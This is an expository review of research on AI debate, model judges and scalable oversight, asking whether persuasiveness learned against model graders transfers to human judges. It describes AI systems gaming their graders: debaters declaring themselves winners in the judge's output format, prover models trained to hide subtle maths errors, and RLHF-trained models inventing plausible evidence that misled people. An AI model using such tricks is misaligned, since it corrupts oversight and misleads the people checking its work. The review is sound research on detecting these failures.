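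The base model and the amount of selection also varied together, so the result can't isolate the effect of either. But selection for preferences peculiar to GPT-4-Turbo doesn't seem to explain it. GPT-3.5-Turbo had more selection, with 16 drafts to Claude's four. If the extra selection had mainly added features that appeal to models, GPT-3.5-Turbo should have done worse with people than its rating predicted, but compared with Claude, it did better.

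The model judges also disagree with one another about these two debaters. Out of 20 debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 ranked 9th and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 ranked 16th when GPT-4-Turbo judged. They ranked 11th and 16th when Claude 2.1 judged, and 13th and 14th when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. The near-tie among human judges is therefore close to the result with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, but the combined ratings don't show this. Disagreement over a single pair of debaters is weak evidence of a general difference between people and models.

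### What won people over

Khan and colleagues examined all 161 mistakes in the main test to find out why people chose wrong answers. They read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, and often assigned more than one cause to a mistake. People were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies.

In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly. Often it didn't use a passage in the story that clearly supported the correct answer or refuted the opponent. Sometimes it repeated a quotation from an earlier round instead of offering new evidence. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, it failed to respond adequately to the opponent, and in an overlapping 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

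The judges' own reasoning caused fewer of the mistakes. Inattention contributed to 25% of them, but mistaken intuition to only 5% and invalid logic to 2%. Khan and colleagues therefore regard the debaters, not the judges, as the main limit on accuracy.

Quotations mattered in consultancy as well, but judges struggled to get the consultant to reveal the right ones. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant could quote passages that seemed to support its answer and leave out those that refuted it, and the judge couldn't tell whether it was hiding evidence or there was none to find. The judge had believed a consultant who offered no plausible evidence in only 14% of the wrong verdicts.

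The judges described their decisions in much the same way. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire after the fourth batch, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. None said they usually decided after the first round, so the later rounds probably mattered to them too.

The researchers examined only the mistakes in their error analysis. Debaters with the correct answer may also have chosen poor quotations in many of the debates they won, in which case the 67% figure would overstate how much the choice of quotations affects the outcome. The researchers also knew the correct answers when they assigned the causes, and a missed passage looks more obvious to someone who knows what it proves. The questionnaire doesn't have this problem, but it records what people think persuades them, which may differ from what actually does.

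Still, quotations are the most plausible reason that debaters selected by a model judge would also persuade people. In the tournament, stronger debaters tended to use longer verified quotations and fewer invented ones. GPT-4-Turbo quoted accurately most of the time, while Claude 2.1 used more quotations but shorter ones. However, as a judge, GPT-4-Turbo discounted unverified quotations only after careful prompting.

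The preference model has no access to the story, so it can't detect when the debater has overlooked the decisive passage. A draft that quotes the passage may score higher than the others, but if none of the 16 drafts does, the preference model can only choose the one that best presents weaker evidence. That may be why bad quotations remained the main cause of error even with best-of-16.

Some of the mistakes may be due to chance in what the debaters wrote. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98% by combining up to six people's verdicts on the same question and weighting them by confidence. Each person had read a different transcript, so the extra verdicts could make up for a careless judge or for a debater that happened to choose the wrong passage, but the researchers couldn't tell which mattered more.

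Debates on other subjects may not give people and models a shared standard as clear as verified quotations. Khan and colleagues also tested debate without a hidden text, using GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten sets of questions. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than asking a single model directly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports smaller differences between debaters, in both ratings and judge accuracy, on tasks without hidden text. The paper suggests that judges depend more on debaters when they can't get the information themselves. These tests used model judges, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, still describes experiments with people as a key need.

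## What did debaters learn when their weights were trained, and did it convince other judges?

Khan and colleagues collected human verdicts on debaters whose weights had not been trained for debate. Two early studies did train debaters' weights, using QuALITY stories and a model judge, and the debaters in both got better at winning. Neither study asked people to judge the debates, so the evidence on transfer to human judges is indirect. It consists of what the trained debaters wrote and, in the second study, how another model judged it.

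### Claude 2 writes opening statements

In the design Bowman described in 2023, a human judge's stated confidence sets the debaters' rewards. If the judge is 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and the debater for B gets a small penalty. Radhakrishnan, in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), kept the idea but replaced the human judge with a model. The judge and the debaters all started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2.

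Each debate had a single turn because, in earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Each debater wrote one opening statement without seeing the other's and tried to rebut the objections it expected.

The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. The winning debater received the difference between the logits for the two answers, and the losing debater received minus that amount. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the judge's odds, so a debater receives 2.2 when the judge is 90% confident in its answer and 4.6 when the judge is 99% confident. Moving the judge from 90% to 99% raises the reward slightly more than moving it from 50% to 90%. The reward has no upper limit, so a phrase that makes an already convinced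 judge nearly certain can raise it a lot.

Radhakrishnan trained debaters by reinforcement learning on 1,586 questions and tested them on another 500. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with both training and best-of-N selection, and the two gains were additive. In the main runs, the judge was also trained on the correct answers. A second, "blind" judge received the same training but saw only the questions and the two options.

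| Training step | Accuracy of the judge that read the debate | Accuracy of the blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

These figures average over all the debaters, strong and weak, so the gain reflects a better judge and not better debaters. The debaters had become more persuasive to the judge, but when Radhakrishnan compared accuracy with the debaters' ratings, stronger debaters didn't clearly make any of the judges more accurate. Radhakrishnan thought this probably reflected the limited abilities of the models at the time.

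When only the debater was being trained, it picked up a stock opening that worked on the judge. When arguing for the wrong answer, it conceded that the correct one might look right at first glance, then claimed that a closer look favoured its own. Radhakrishnan reports that training the judge in parallel eliminated the problem. That makes sense, because a judge trained on correct answers will soon learn that this opening goes with wrong ones. But the remedy requires an answer key, which developers won't have for the questions that debate is meant to handle. It is unknown whether the opening would have worked on people, but it is a familiar rhetorical move, and some readers might well have liked it.

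The only human check was that Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written each one. The debater seemed to be learning to find the best evidence and line of argument for whichever answer it had. A reader asked whether the debaters had started to write in ways that people couldn't follow, perhaps to trick the judge. Radhakrishnan had seen nothing like that but didn't rule it out with further training. These observations are mildly reassuring about a run of 50 steps, but they don't measure persuasion, because one expert reader was assessing quality rather than choosing between answers without access to the story.

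One of the published examples shows how good evidence and persuasive evidence can differ. The question asked whether a character called Dan took another, Blote, to a time machine factory or a prison. The correct answer is the prison. The debater for the factory quotes Blote on arrival, admiring machines of "a bar-type construction", and the software marks the quotation as verified. Blote has apparently mistaken the bars of a cell for machinery. The other debater quotes the moment when Dan, looking for a place "where they do time", steers through a barred door. The software marks this quotation as unverified, perhaps because the strict check caught a small copying error. A person might get the joke and see that both quotations point to a prison. A judge that followed its instructions to trust only verified quotations would have a reason to choose the factory. Both arguments came from the strongest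 debater, after 50 steps of training and with best-of-16.

### A judge tuned on human verdicts

Arnesen and colleagues wanted a judge that was harder to exploit. Untuned GPT-4-Turbo sided with consultants 72% of the time even before they were trained in consultancy, though the consultants were right only half the time. Its stated confidence was also unreliable, which is a serious flaw when that confidence is the training reward.

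*NYU Debate Training Update* (2024), an interim report on the same project by the NYU Alignment Research Group, describes two crude tricks that worked on the untuned judge. The first was to open and close a speech for the wrong answer by restating the question and declaring that answer correct. The second was to end the speech with a line, written in the judge's output format, that named the speaker as the winner. Both raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points.

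Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo to predict the human judge's verdict and confidence, using 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier studies with human judges. They then used the probability the model assigned to each debater's name, which was better calibrated than the confidence percentage it wrote.

In the interim experiments, which used different debaters, tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 69% to 74%. It also lowered the Brier score, the average squared gap between the judge's probabilities and the truth, from 0.29 to 0.17. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Both tricks stopped working, and the judge no longer favoured consultants.

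### How the debaters learned

The debater was a version of Llama 3, a small open-weight model from Meta. It was first trained to imitate 2,574 speeches, 564 written by human debaters and 2,010 generated by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32, the setting Khan and colleagues had used in their tournament. This first stage therefore already included arguments that a model had selected for persuasiveness.

To get the pairs of speeches that preference learning compares, Arnesen and colleagues branched each two-turn debate:

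1. They pick one debater as the target. It writes two opening speeches and its opponent writes one, which gives two versions of the debate.
2. In each version, the target writes two second speeches and the opponent writes one, which gives four complete debates.
3. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the target's answer each time.
4. The reward for a second speech is the confidence in the one debate that contains it. The reward for an opening speech is the average over the two debates that contain it.

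Suppose the judge's confidence is 80% and 60% in the two debates that share one opening speech, and 50% and 30% in the two that share the other. The opening speeches then get average scores of 70% and 40%. Under the rule σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)) with γ = 7, the target probability of preferring the better opening is about 89%. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Arnesen and colleagues modified, would set this target at 100% however small the difference.

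Training compares the target with the preference implied by the debater's current weights:

implied preference for speech y₀ over speech y₁ = σ(β × [log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁))])

Here π(y) is the probability that the debater now writes speech y, and π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability of writing it. The constant β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly training keeps the debater close to the starting model. The main part of the loss is smallest when the implied preference equals the target. A small extra term raises the probability of the better speech.

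If the two preferences matched for every pair, the debater would write each speech with a probability proportional to:

(starting probability) × exp((γ/β) × r) = (starting probability) × exp(14 × r)

Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has an ideal outcome of the same form, but here the reward is the judge's confidence, which can't exceed 1. A speech that makes the judge certain can become at most e⁷, or about 1,100, times more likely relative to one that leaves the judge at 50%. An exploit that the starting model wrote once in a million speeches would turn up only about once in a thousand. Real training won't reach this ideal exactly, but the calculation suggests that the optimisation was fairly gentle, which limits what we can conclude from the study about longer or harder training.

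The same calculation has no such upper limit with Radhakrishnan's reward. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a debater with the log odds as its reward, but it won only 42% of its debates against the one trained on plain confidence.

They trained a consultant by nearly the same method, but after a brief search over settings they chose γ = 10, which makes the multiplier in the exponent 20 instead of 14. This raises the corresponding limit for an exploit from about 1,100 to about 22,000. The consultant therefore had more room to develop judge-specific exploits, even apart from having no opponent.

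### More quotations, and some odd ones

Arnesen and colleagues compared copies of the model saved at different points in training. Against an average opponent from this group, the starting debater won 31% of the time and the fully trained one won 67%. In direct debates, the trained debater beat the starting one 82.5% of the time, a lead of about 270 Elo points. For comparison, best-of-16 gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 214-point lead over its plain version in the tournament by Khan and colleagues, although with a different judge.

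Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points between the starting debater and the fully trained one. Arnesen and colleagues didn't update the judge during this training, so the gain must come from what the debaters wrote, unlike the gain in Radhakrishnan's table. They report a p-value below one in a million. With one verdict on each of the 433 test questions, a 4-point gain is about 17 verdicts, and the p-value would be above one in 100,000 even if every change had gone the right way. The calculation presumably pools several verdicts on each question, and those aren't independent evidence about new questions.

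The consultant also became more persuasive. The judge sided with it 36% of the time before training and 50% after (the paper also gives 52%), but judge accuracy showed no clear trend. Average accuracy in consultancy was 68%. If it stayed there throughout training, the judge would have sided with consultants arguing for the wrong answer about 18% of the time at the start and 32% at the end, with the same 14-point rise for consultants arguing for the correct answer.

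The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. The consultant used 70% fewer quotations than before training, though the drop was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. Radhakrishnan, by contrast, found that the amount of quoted material stayed roughly constant during training.

The number of quoted words doesn't show whether the quotations are relevant, though, and the published transcripts contain some strange ones. In one debate, a fully trained debater argues that a man wanted to marry his girlfriend forever. As proof of his commitment, it quotes a long passage in which he kicks a broken lift door and limps home to telephone a complaint. Its opponent, a copy of the same model, claims that a quotation isn't in the story and then quotes the same passage. The researchers picked the two questions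 in these transcripts at random, but two are too few to show how common this behaviour is.

The interim report has a better measure of relevance. The researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo only the quotations from a speech and asked which answer they supported. It identified the speaker's side between 59% and 72% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the speech. It did best with quotations from the DPO-trained model, but the researchers considered the difference too small to support a conclusion. Training clearly made debaters quote more, but the evidence that it made their quotations more relevant is weaker.

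The consultant's fall in quotations may also be partly due to formatting. In one sample, the consultant before training puts a sentence from the story inside the special marks that let the software verify it, while the fully trained consultant, answering the same question, puts that sentence in ordinary quotation marks. If the researchers counted only marked quotations, the count would fall even though the evidence was still there. The judge was instructed to trust nothing outside the marks, so if the consultant gained support while dropping them, the judge was not fully following its instructions.

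### What the opponent contributed

In the question session after *Empirical Progress on Debate*, someone asked Michael whether rewarding good debaters would also reward manipulation. Michael replied that the method has to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation. The study Michael had just finished with Arnesen and Rein offers little sign that debaters do this.

The researchers tested two new versions of consultancy to find out where debate's advantage came from. In "ensembled" consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. In "double" consultancy, the judge reads both consultants side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's speech. Judges were 68% accurate with ordinary consultancy, 72% with the ensembled version, 75% with the double version and 77% with debate. Most of debate's advantage therefore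 came from the judge hearing a case for each answer and comparing them. Being able to reply added at most 2 points, and debates with one turn, in which nobody can reply, gave the same accuracy as debates with two.

Training against an opponent could still affect what models learn. A consultant can win over a judge with unsupported claims if the judge has nothing to compare them with, but the same claims may look weak beside a speech full of evidence. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with models trained for a single turn. With one turn, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, and only the models' training differs. From halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the final comparison. The earlier experiments in the interim report had found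 no significant difference between the two formats (p = 0.38), but they included both models trained for debate and models that had only imitated transcripts.

This protection works only if a judge who sees both the trick and the better evidence finds the evidence more convincing.

### A second opinion from GPT-4o

To test whether the new habits also worked on a judge not used in training, Arnesen and colleagues had an untuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, assess the same checkpoints. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debaters may have learned generally useful ways of arguing, and that the consultants learned features that convince only the judge they trained against.

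The consultants' repetition and missing quotations fit that interpretation. The correlations are weaker support than they seem, because a correlation measures how consistently two sets of numbers move together, not how far each one moves. Suppose the debaters' win rate rose from 31% to 67% with the training judge and rose proportionally from 48% to 52% with GPT-4o. The correlation would be 1, but only a ninth of the gain would have transferred to GPT-4o.

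A high correlation also wouldn't rule out exploits that developed alongside real skill. If half of each gain came from better evidence and half from a trick that worked only on the training judge, the two win rates would still rise together. Any training run that teaches generally useful skills tends to produce this shared trend. The correlation of 0.98 therefore shows that some of what the debaters learned also worked on GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o ranked the checkpoints in much the same order as the training judge. The size of the gain with GPT-4o would be a better measure of transfer.

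The lower figure is also uncertain, because it rests on only a few checkpoints from one training run. With six independent checkpoints, for example, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.51 would run from about −0.5 to 0.9. Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so even that interval is probably too narrow.

The consultants' win rates also covered a smaller range (14 to 16 points, compared with 36 for the debaters), so random noise affects their correlation more. This can explain only part of the difference in correlation. If the two judges responded to real improvement in the same way, the amount of noise that lowers the debaters' correlation to 0.98 would lower the consultants' to about 0.9.

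GPT-4o's weaknesses as a judge might explain more of it. Arnesen and colleagues had tuned GPT-4-Turbo to stop it agreeing with consultants too readily, but they didn't tune GPT-4o. If GPT-4o believed most consultants from the start, its verdicts could hardly show them becoming more persuasive, and any small changes would be mostly chance. The consultants may still have learned things that would persuade a more careful reader. The same tendency does less harm in debate, where a judge can't agree with both sides.

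The debaters' result could also make transfer to people look better than it is. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same developer and may share weaknesses, such as giving credit for a long verified quotation whether or not it proves anything. A human judge might be less persuaded by a quotation like the one about the kicked lift door.

### How far does the tuned judge stand in for people?

A debater that trains against a judge tuned on human verdicts is, in a sense, training indirectly against people. Tuning made the judge more like people by removing at least two weaknesses that most people wouldn't have, since a line announcing the speaker's victory is unlikely to fool a human reader.

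The judge model may have learned less about what misleads people. About 90% of the human verdicts in the tuning data were correct, so they were nearly the same as the correct answers. Only around 160 of the 1,611 examples could have shown the model which wrong arguments people believe. The confidence ratings carry more information, because they distinguish a case that barely convinced someone from one that left no doubt. The NYU Alignment Research Group preferred human verdicts because they came with these ratings. When it tried tuning on the correct answers instead, the judge was less well calibrated, probably because those answers don't include degrees of confidence.

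Some of the labels didn't match what the model was reading. For consultancies from the study by Khan and colleagues, the model saw only the consultant's first speech but had to predict the verdict a person gave after the third. Arnesen and colleagues defend this by arguing that later verdicts are more accurate and that extra rounds had made little difference to accuracy in earlier work. That is reasonable if the aim is an accurate judge, but it is a problem for imitating people, because the model learned to predict reactions to speeches it hadn't seen.

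The tests of the tuned judge also compared its verdicts with the correct answers. They didn't measure whether it agreed with people about which of two speeches for the same side is more convincing.

The judge's tuning data also came from human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo, while the debaters in training were small Llama models. This difference may have mattered, because the tuned judge sided with the starting Llama consultant only 36% of the time. A well-calibrated judge should side with consultants about half the time, since they are right half the time. Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the low rate reflected the consultant's lack of skill or the judge's unfamiliarity with its writing. If unfamiliarity was the cause, part of the consultant's later gain may have come from sounding more like the speeches in the tuning data. Human judges, who weren't trained on those speeches, might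 not have noticed any change.

### Still no trained debaters in front of people

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained debaters against a model judge and then measured how well they persuade people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that trained debaters, and the studies it lists used model judges. Its own experiments collected 507 human judgments, but the debaters were prompted copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with no debate training. Kenton and colleagues also used only a model as judge, and they caution that people overseeing a superhuman system may fail in different ways.

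Several other studies include some of the parts needed to answer this question. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), trained models by reinforcement learning in a different form of debate, on tasks whose answers a program can check. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) used selection to imitate debate training, with newer models and only model judges. On a set of programming questions, selecting proposed solutions for the judge's approval made them win more often but be correct less often. Adding a critic removed the effect.

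*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a method that evolves the debaters' instructions rather than training their weights, keeping the instructions that do best with a model judge. Some early instructions tell the debater to lie, invent data or exaggerate its qualifications. One of the higher-rated instructions in the fifth generation tells it to begin by establishing its credentials and to stress its "unparalleled expertise". A debater's credentials aren't evidence about a story, so the high rating looks like a weakness of the judge, though people also defer to claimed expertise.

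*Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) used human judges. Its debater, TreeDebater, gets its advantage from planning its arguments, not from training against a judge. Three listeners scored each stage of a debate and voted before and after it, and TreeDebater changed more opinions than the system it was compared with. However, when both sides argued reasonably well, the listeners' verdicts depended more on what they already believed about the motion than on either side's strategy. The debaters trained by Radhakrishnan and by Arnesen and colleagues answer questions about unfamiliar science fiction stories, on which judges have few prior beliefs, so even a test with human judges would not show how prior beliefs affect verdicts.

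## When models are trained to convince a model grader outside debate, are people convinced too?

In two studies from 2024, researchers trained a model to win approval from an automatic grader and then had people judge what the model wrote. Neither study is a debate, because no opponent replies to the model, but they are the closest evidence on whether persuasiveness learned from a model grader carries over to people. Both suggest that it does, and that the training can make people easier to mislead, though each study has a serious weakness.

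### A prover and a much smaller verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

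The proposed remedy is a game between two models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, writes a step-by-step solution, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover is randomly assigned one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect ones that convince it. The sneaky prover is told to include a subtle flaw and that it will get negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. It is therefore following instructions when it deceives, like a consultant assigned the wrong answer, and training makes it better at deceiving.

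Training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns from solutions already known to be correct or incorrect. Given a correct solution z₁ and an incorrect solution z₂ to the same problem, training raises σ(V(z₁) − V(z₂)), where V is the verifier's score.
2. The verifier's weights stay fixed while reinforcement learning trains the prover in both roles. In the main run, this phase stops once the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
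3. The next round starts again from the original weights of both models, but the verifier's training data now include solutions by the provers from earlier rounds.

The prover's reward depends on V′, a solution's score minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role.

| Score | Correctness fits the role | Correctness doesn't fit the role |
|---|---|---|
| Above average (V′ > 0) | V′ | −V′ |
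| Average or below | −1 | −1 |

This reward puts convincing the verifier ahead of getting the problem right. In the helpful role, the prover loses 0.5 for an incorrect solution with V′ = 0.5, but loses 1 for a correct solution that scores just below average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, and training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise which role had written a solution instead of whether it contained a mistake. A very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout that training run, but with the preferred reward it did little better than chance by the last round.

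The paper also proves a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover then responds as well as it can. At any stable outcome, the verifier accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct, and rejects every incorrect solution that any prover could write. The theorem covers only the verifier, so only a test on people could show whether they would also find the solutions easier to judge.

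### What people could check in 45 seconds

For the main test, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors and gave them at most 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors made 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balance of correct and incorrect solutions from every version of the prover.

People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as accurately as the untrained model's, although the trained prover solved many more problems. OpenAI reports that this training improved problem-solving half as much as training for correctness alone did.

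If accuracy rose over the rounds and ended level with the untrained model, it must have been lower in the early rounds. Training against the first verifier therefore seems to have made solutions harder for people to check, and later rounds reversed this. That recovery is still a gain for people from training against a model, but a smaller one than a steady rise above the starting point.

The main test measures judge accuracy rather than persuasiveness. Because some solutions were correct and others incorrect, people could have become more accurate by accepting more of the correct ones, catching more of the prover's honest mistakes, or both.

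The sneaky prover's result is closer to a measure of persuasiveness, since nearly all its solutions are wrong by the end of a round. People judged its solutions fairly accurately at first but became less accurate over the rounds, which suggests that the prover, trained to fool the verifier, had also become better at fooling people.

However, this result comes from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part, and they had at most one minute per solution. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so the effect of the training can't be separated from the effects of practice and fatigue. Practice would have hidden part of the decline by making the contractors better at spotting errors, while fatigue would have made them worse and could have caused the whole decline.

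The same contractors also judged solutions from another training scheme, again in order, and their accuracy didn't change significantly over three rounds. This is slight evidence that fatigue isn't the whole explanation, but a pilot with ten people could easily miss a moderate change.

The solutions themselves are better evidence that the deception became more subtle. Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of each small part of a solution. Over the rounds, the average rating of the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions rose while the lowest rating stayed very low, so the errors became concentrated in fewer places.

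A solution from the first round adds 45 and 90 to get 110, then converts three hours into 150 minutes. One from a later round splits the cost of paint between two flatmates. It correctly adds up 1,150 square feet of wall, then divides by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers and gets 3.25. The correct result is 2.875, so the flatmates need three gallons instead of four and should pay $75 each instead of $100. Every other step follows, and a hurried reader without a calculator could easily miss the error. The improvement was uneven, though, since another solution from late in the same round gives the length of November as 11 days.

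The time limit probably made people and the verifier more alike. A small model that couldn't solve the problem and a person with 45 seconds both have to rely partly on whether a solution looks orderly. Most people would find the error in the paint problem if they had the nine minutes or so that judges took in the study by Khan and colleagues.

### The verifier's size and its retraining

The main human test used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went similarly with verifiers up to about 16 times larger, but broke down with the smallest and largest verifiers.

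When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, the prover began to produce nonsense. Asked for the age of a girl's father, it wrote repeatedly that it would define some "useful concepts" and then gave the answer as 385 dollars, which is a clear example of a judge-specific exploit. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier didn't become harder to fool from round to round.

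Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, while one very similar to the prover makes mistakes that the prover can easily predict. They also acknowledge that poor settings might explain both failures, since they had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier a thousandth of the prover's size.

Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to exploit. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers, using three different rewards, to attack verifiers from each round. After the first round, none of them fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, even with 8,000 training steps. Two of the three rewards produced successful attacks on a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fifth round. Similarly, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that weaker language-model judges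 in a model family were exploited sooner.

Retraining the verifier probably matters at least as much as size. An exploit that works in one round is labelled as incorrect and added to the verifier's next set of training data, so the prover has to find another. One early solution that scored highly with the verifier treats a question about lemonade sales as a riddle and remarks that women who sell lemonade often have lots of family members. Anyone checking the mathematics would reject it. Once the verifier has learned to reject such solutions too, the incorrect ones that still fool it are more like the one about the paint, and those can also fool people.

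If that is right, retraining the grader removes exploits that work only on the model and leaves deception that also works on people. Debaters trained against a better grader could then be more persuasive to people when defending wrong answers, even though the grader itself makes fewer mistakes.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested retraining without the two roles, where the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was correct. Each round continued until fewer than a fifth of the prover's solutions were correct, and the verifier then learned from both the correct and incorrect ones. The prover generally took longer to reach that point in later rounds, which means the verifier had become harder to exploit.

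This was the other scheme in the flawed pilot, and people's accuracy in judging its solutions did not change significantly. The pilot was too small to rule out a benefit, but there is no good evidence that the scheme made solutions easier for people to judge. Of the paper's training schemes, this one has the reward most like a debater's, because both rewards depend only on the judge's approval.

Retraining the verifier relied on known answers to every problem, whatever reward the prover received. A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), has one model solve the problem and trains another to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. The paper leaves testing with people to future work.

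### Reward models that imitate people

Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifier on correct answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead used graders designed to imitate people, which makes some transfer more likely. If people tend to believe confident answers, a reward model fitted to their verdicts can learn to reward confidence. A model trained against that reward model can then learn a way to persuade people without anyone reading its output during training. An off-the-shelf judge such as GPT-4-Turbo has weaknesses too, but nobody has fitted it to the mistakes of a particular group of people.

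Wen and colleagues used three graders, two of which were reward models for questions from QuALITY. One learned from human verdicts on arguments in the study by Khan and colleagues. The other learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose the better of two replies to their own prompts.

The third grader, used for programming problems, was a rule rather than a language model. It rewarded any program that passed a problem's two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in their pilot study mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people.

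The models being trained had about 7 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate human-written arguments or programs, and were then trained against the graders with reinforcement learning. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a story, and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

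| Task and grader | Wrong answers people accepted, before → after training | People's overall error rate, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model from debate-study verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Story questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first pair of figures covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. The models hardly became more accurate at either task, but people's approval of their answers rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three setups.

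For the story questions, nearly all of this gain in persuasiveness seems to have come from wrong answers. If half the model's answers are correct, the consultancy formulas imply that approval minus error equals c − ½, where c is how often people accept correct answers. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points and error by 7.4, so c rose by only about 2 points. With the other reward model, c fell by nearly 10 points by the same calculation. That fall may be chance, since it is based on about 125 correct answers from each version of the model, but there is no sign that correct answers became much more convincing.

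Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. People used the full three minutes on story questions both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people didn't drive the averages.

Wen and colleagues also read the answers and the evaluators' explanations. The models invented evidence about the stories even before training, but it was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments switched sides halfway through. After training, the invented evidence was more plausible and the arguments stayed consistent.

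The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of these programs passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model had never seen the evaluators' tests, so what it learned from two easy tests also worked on tests people wrote.

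In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct instead. The models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect graders. Most of the effect therefore came from the rewards that imitated human judgement, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about the missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the story experiments and found that neither reward model was given the story, and the model being trained was given only the beginning. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, its answer was no for 86% to 88% of them. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn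 more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena setup, giving the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell during training as it had in the original setup. They did not repeat the human study or test the other reward model. They found a milder version of the fault in the programming setup, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

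Chandna and colleagues regard these as bugs that make the experiment unrepresentative of ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was intentional, because people often can't check long texts either. Chandna and colleagues have the stronger argument, at least about the claim that standard training misleads people by accident, because Wen and colleagues don't mention either restriction in the original paper and a developer would normally avoid both.

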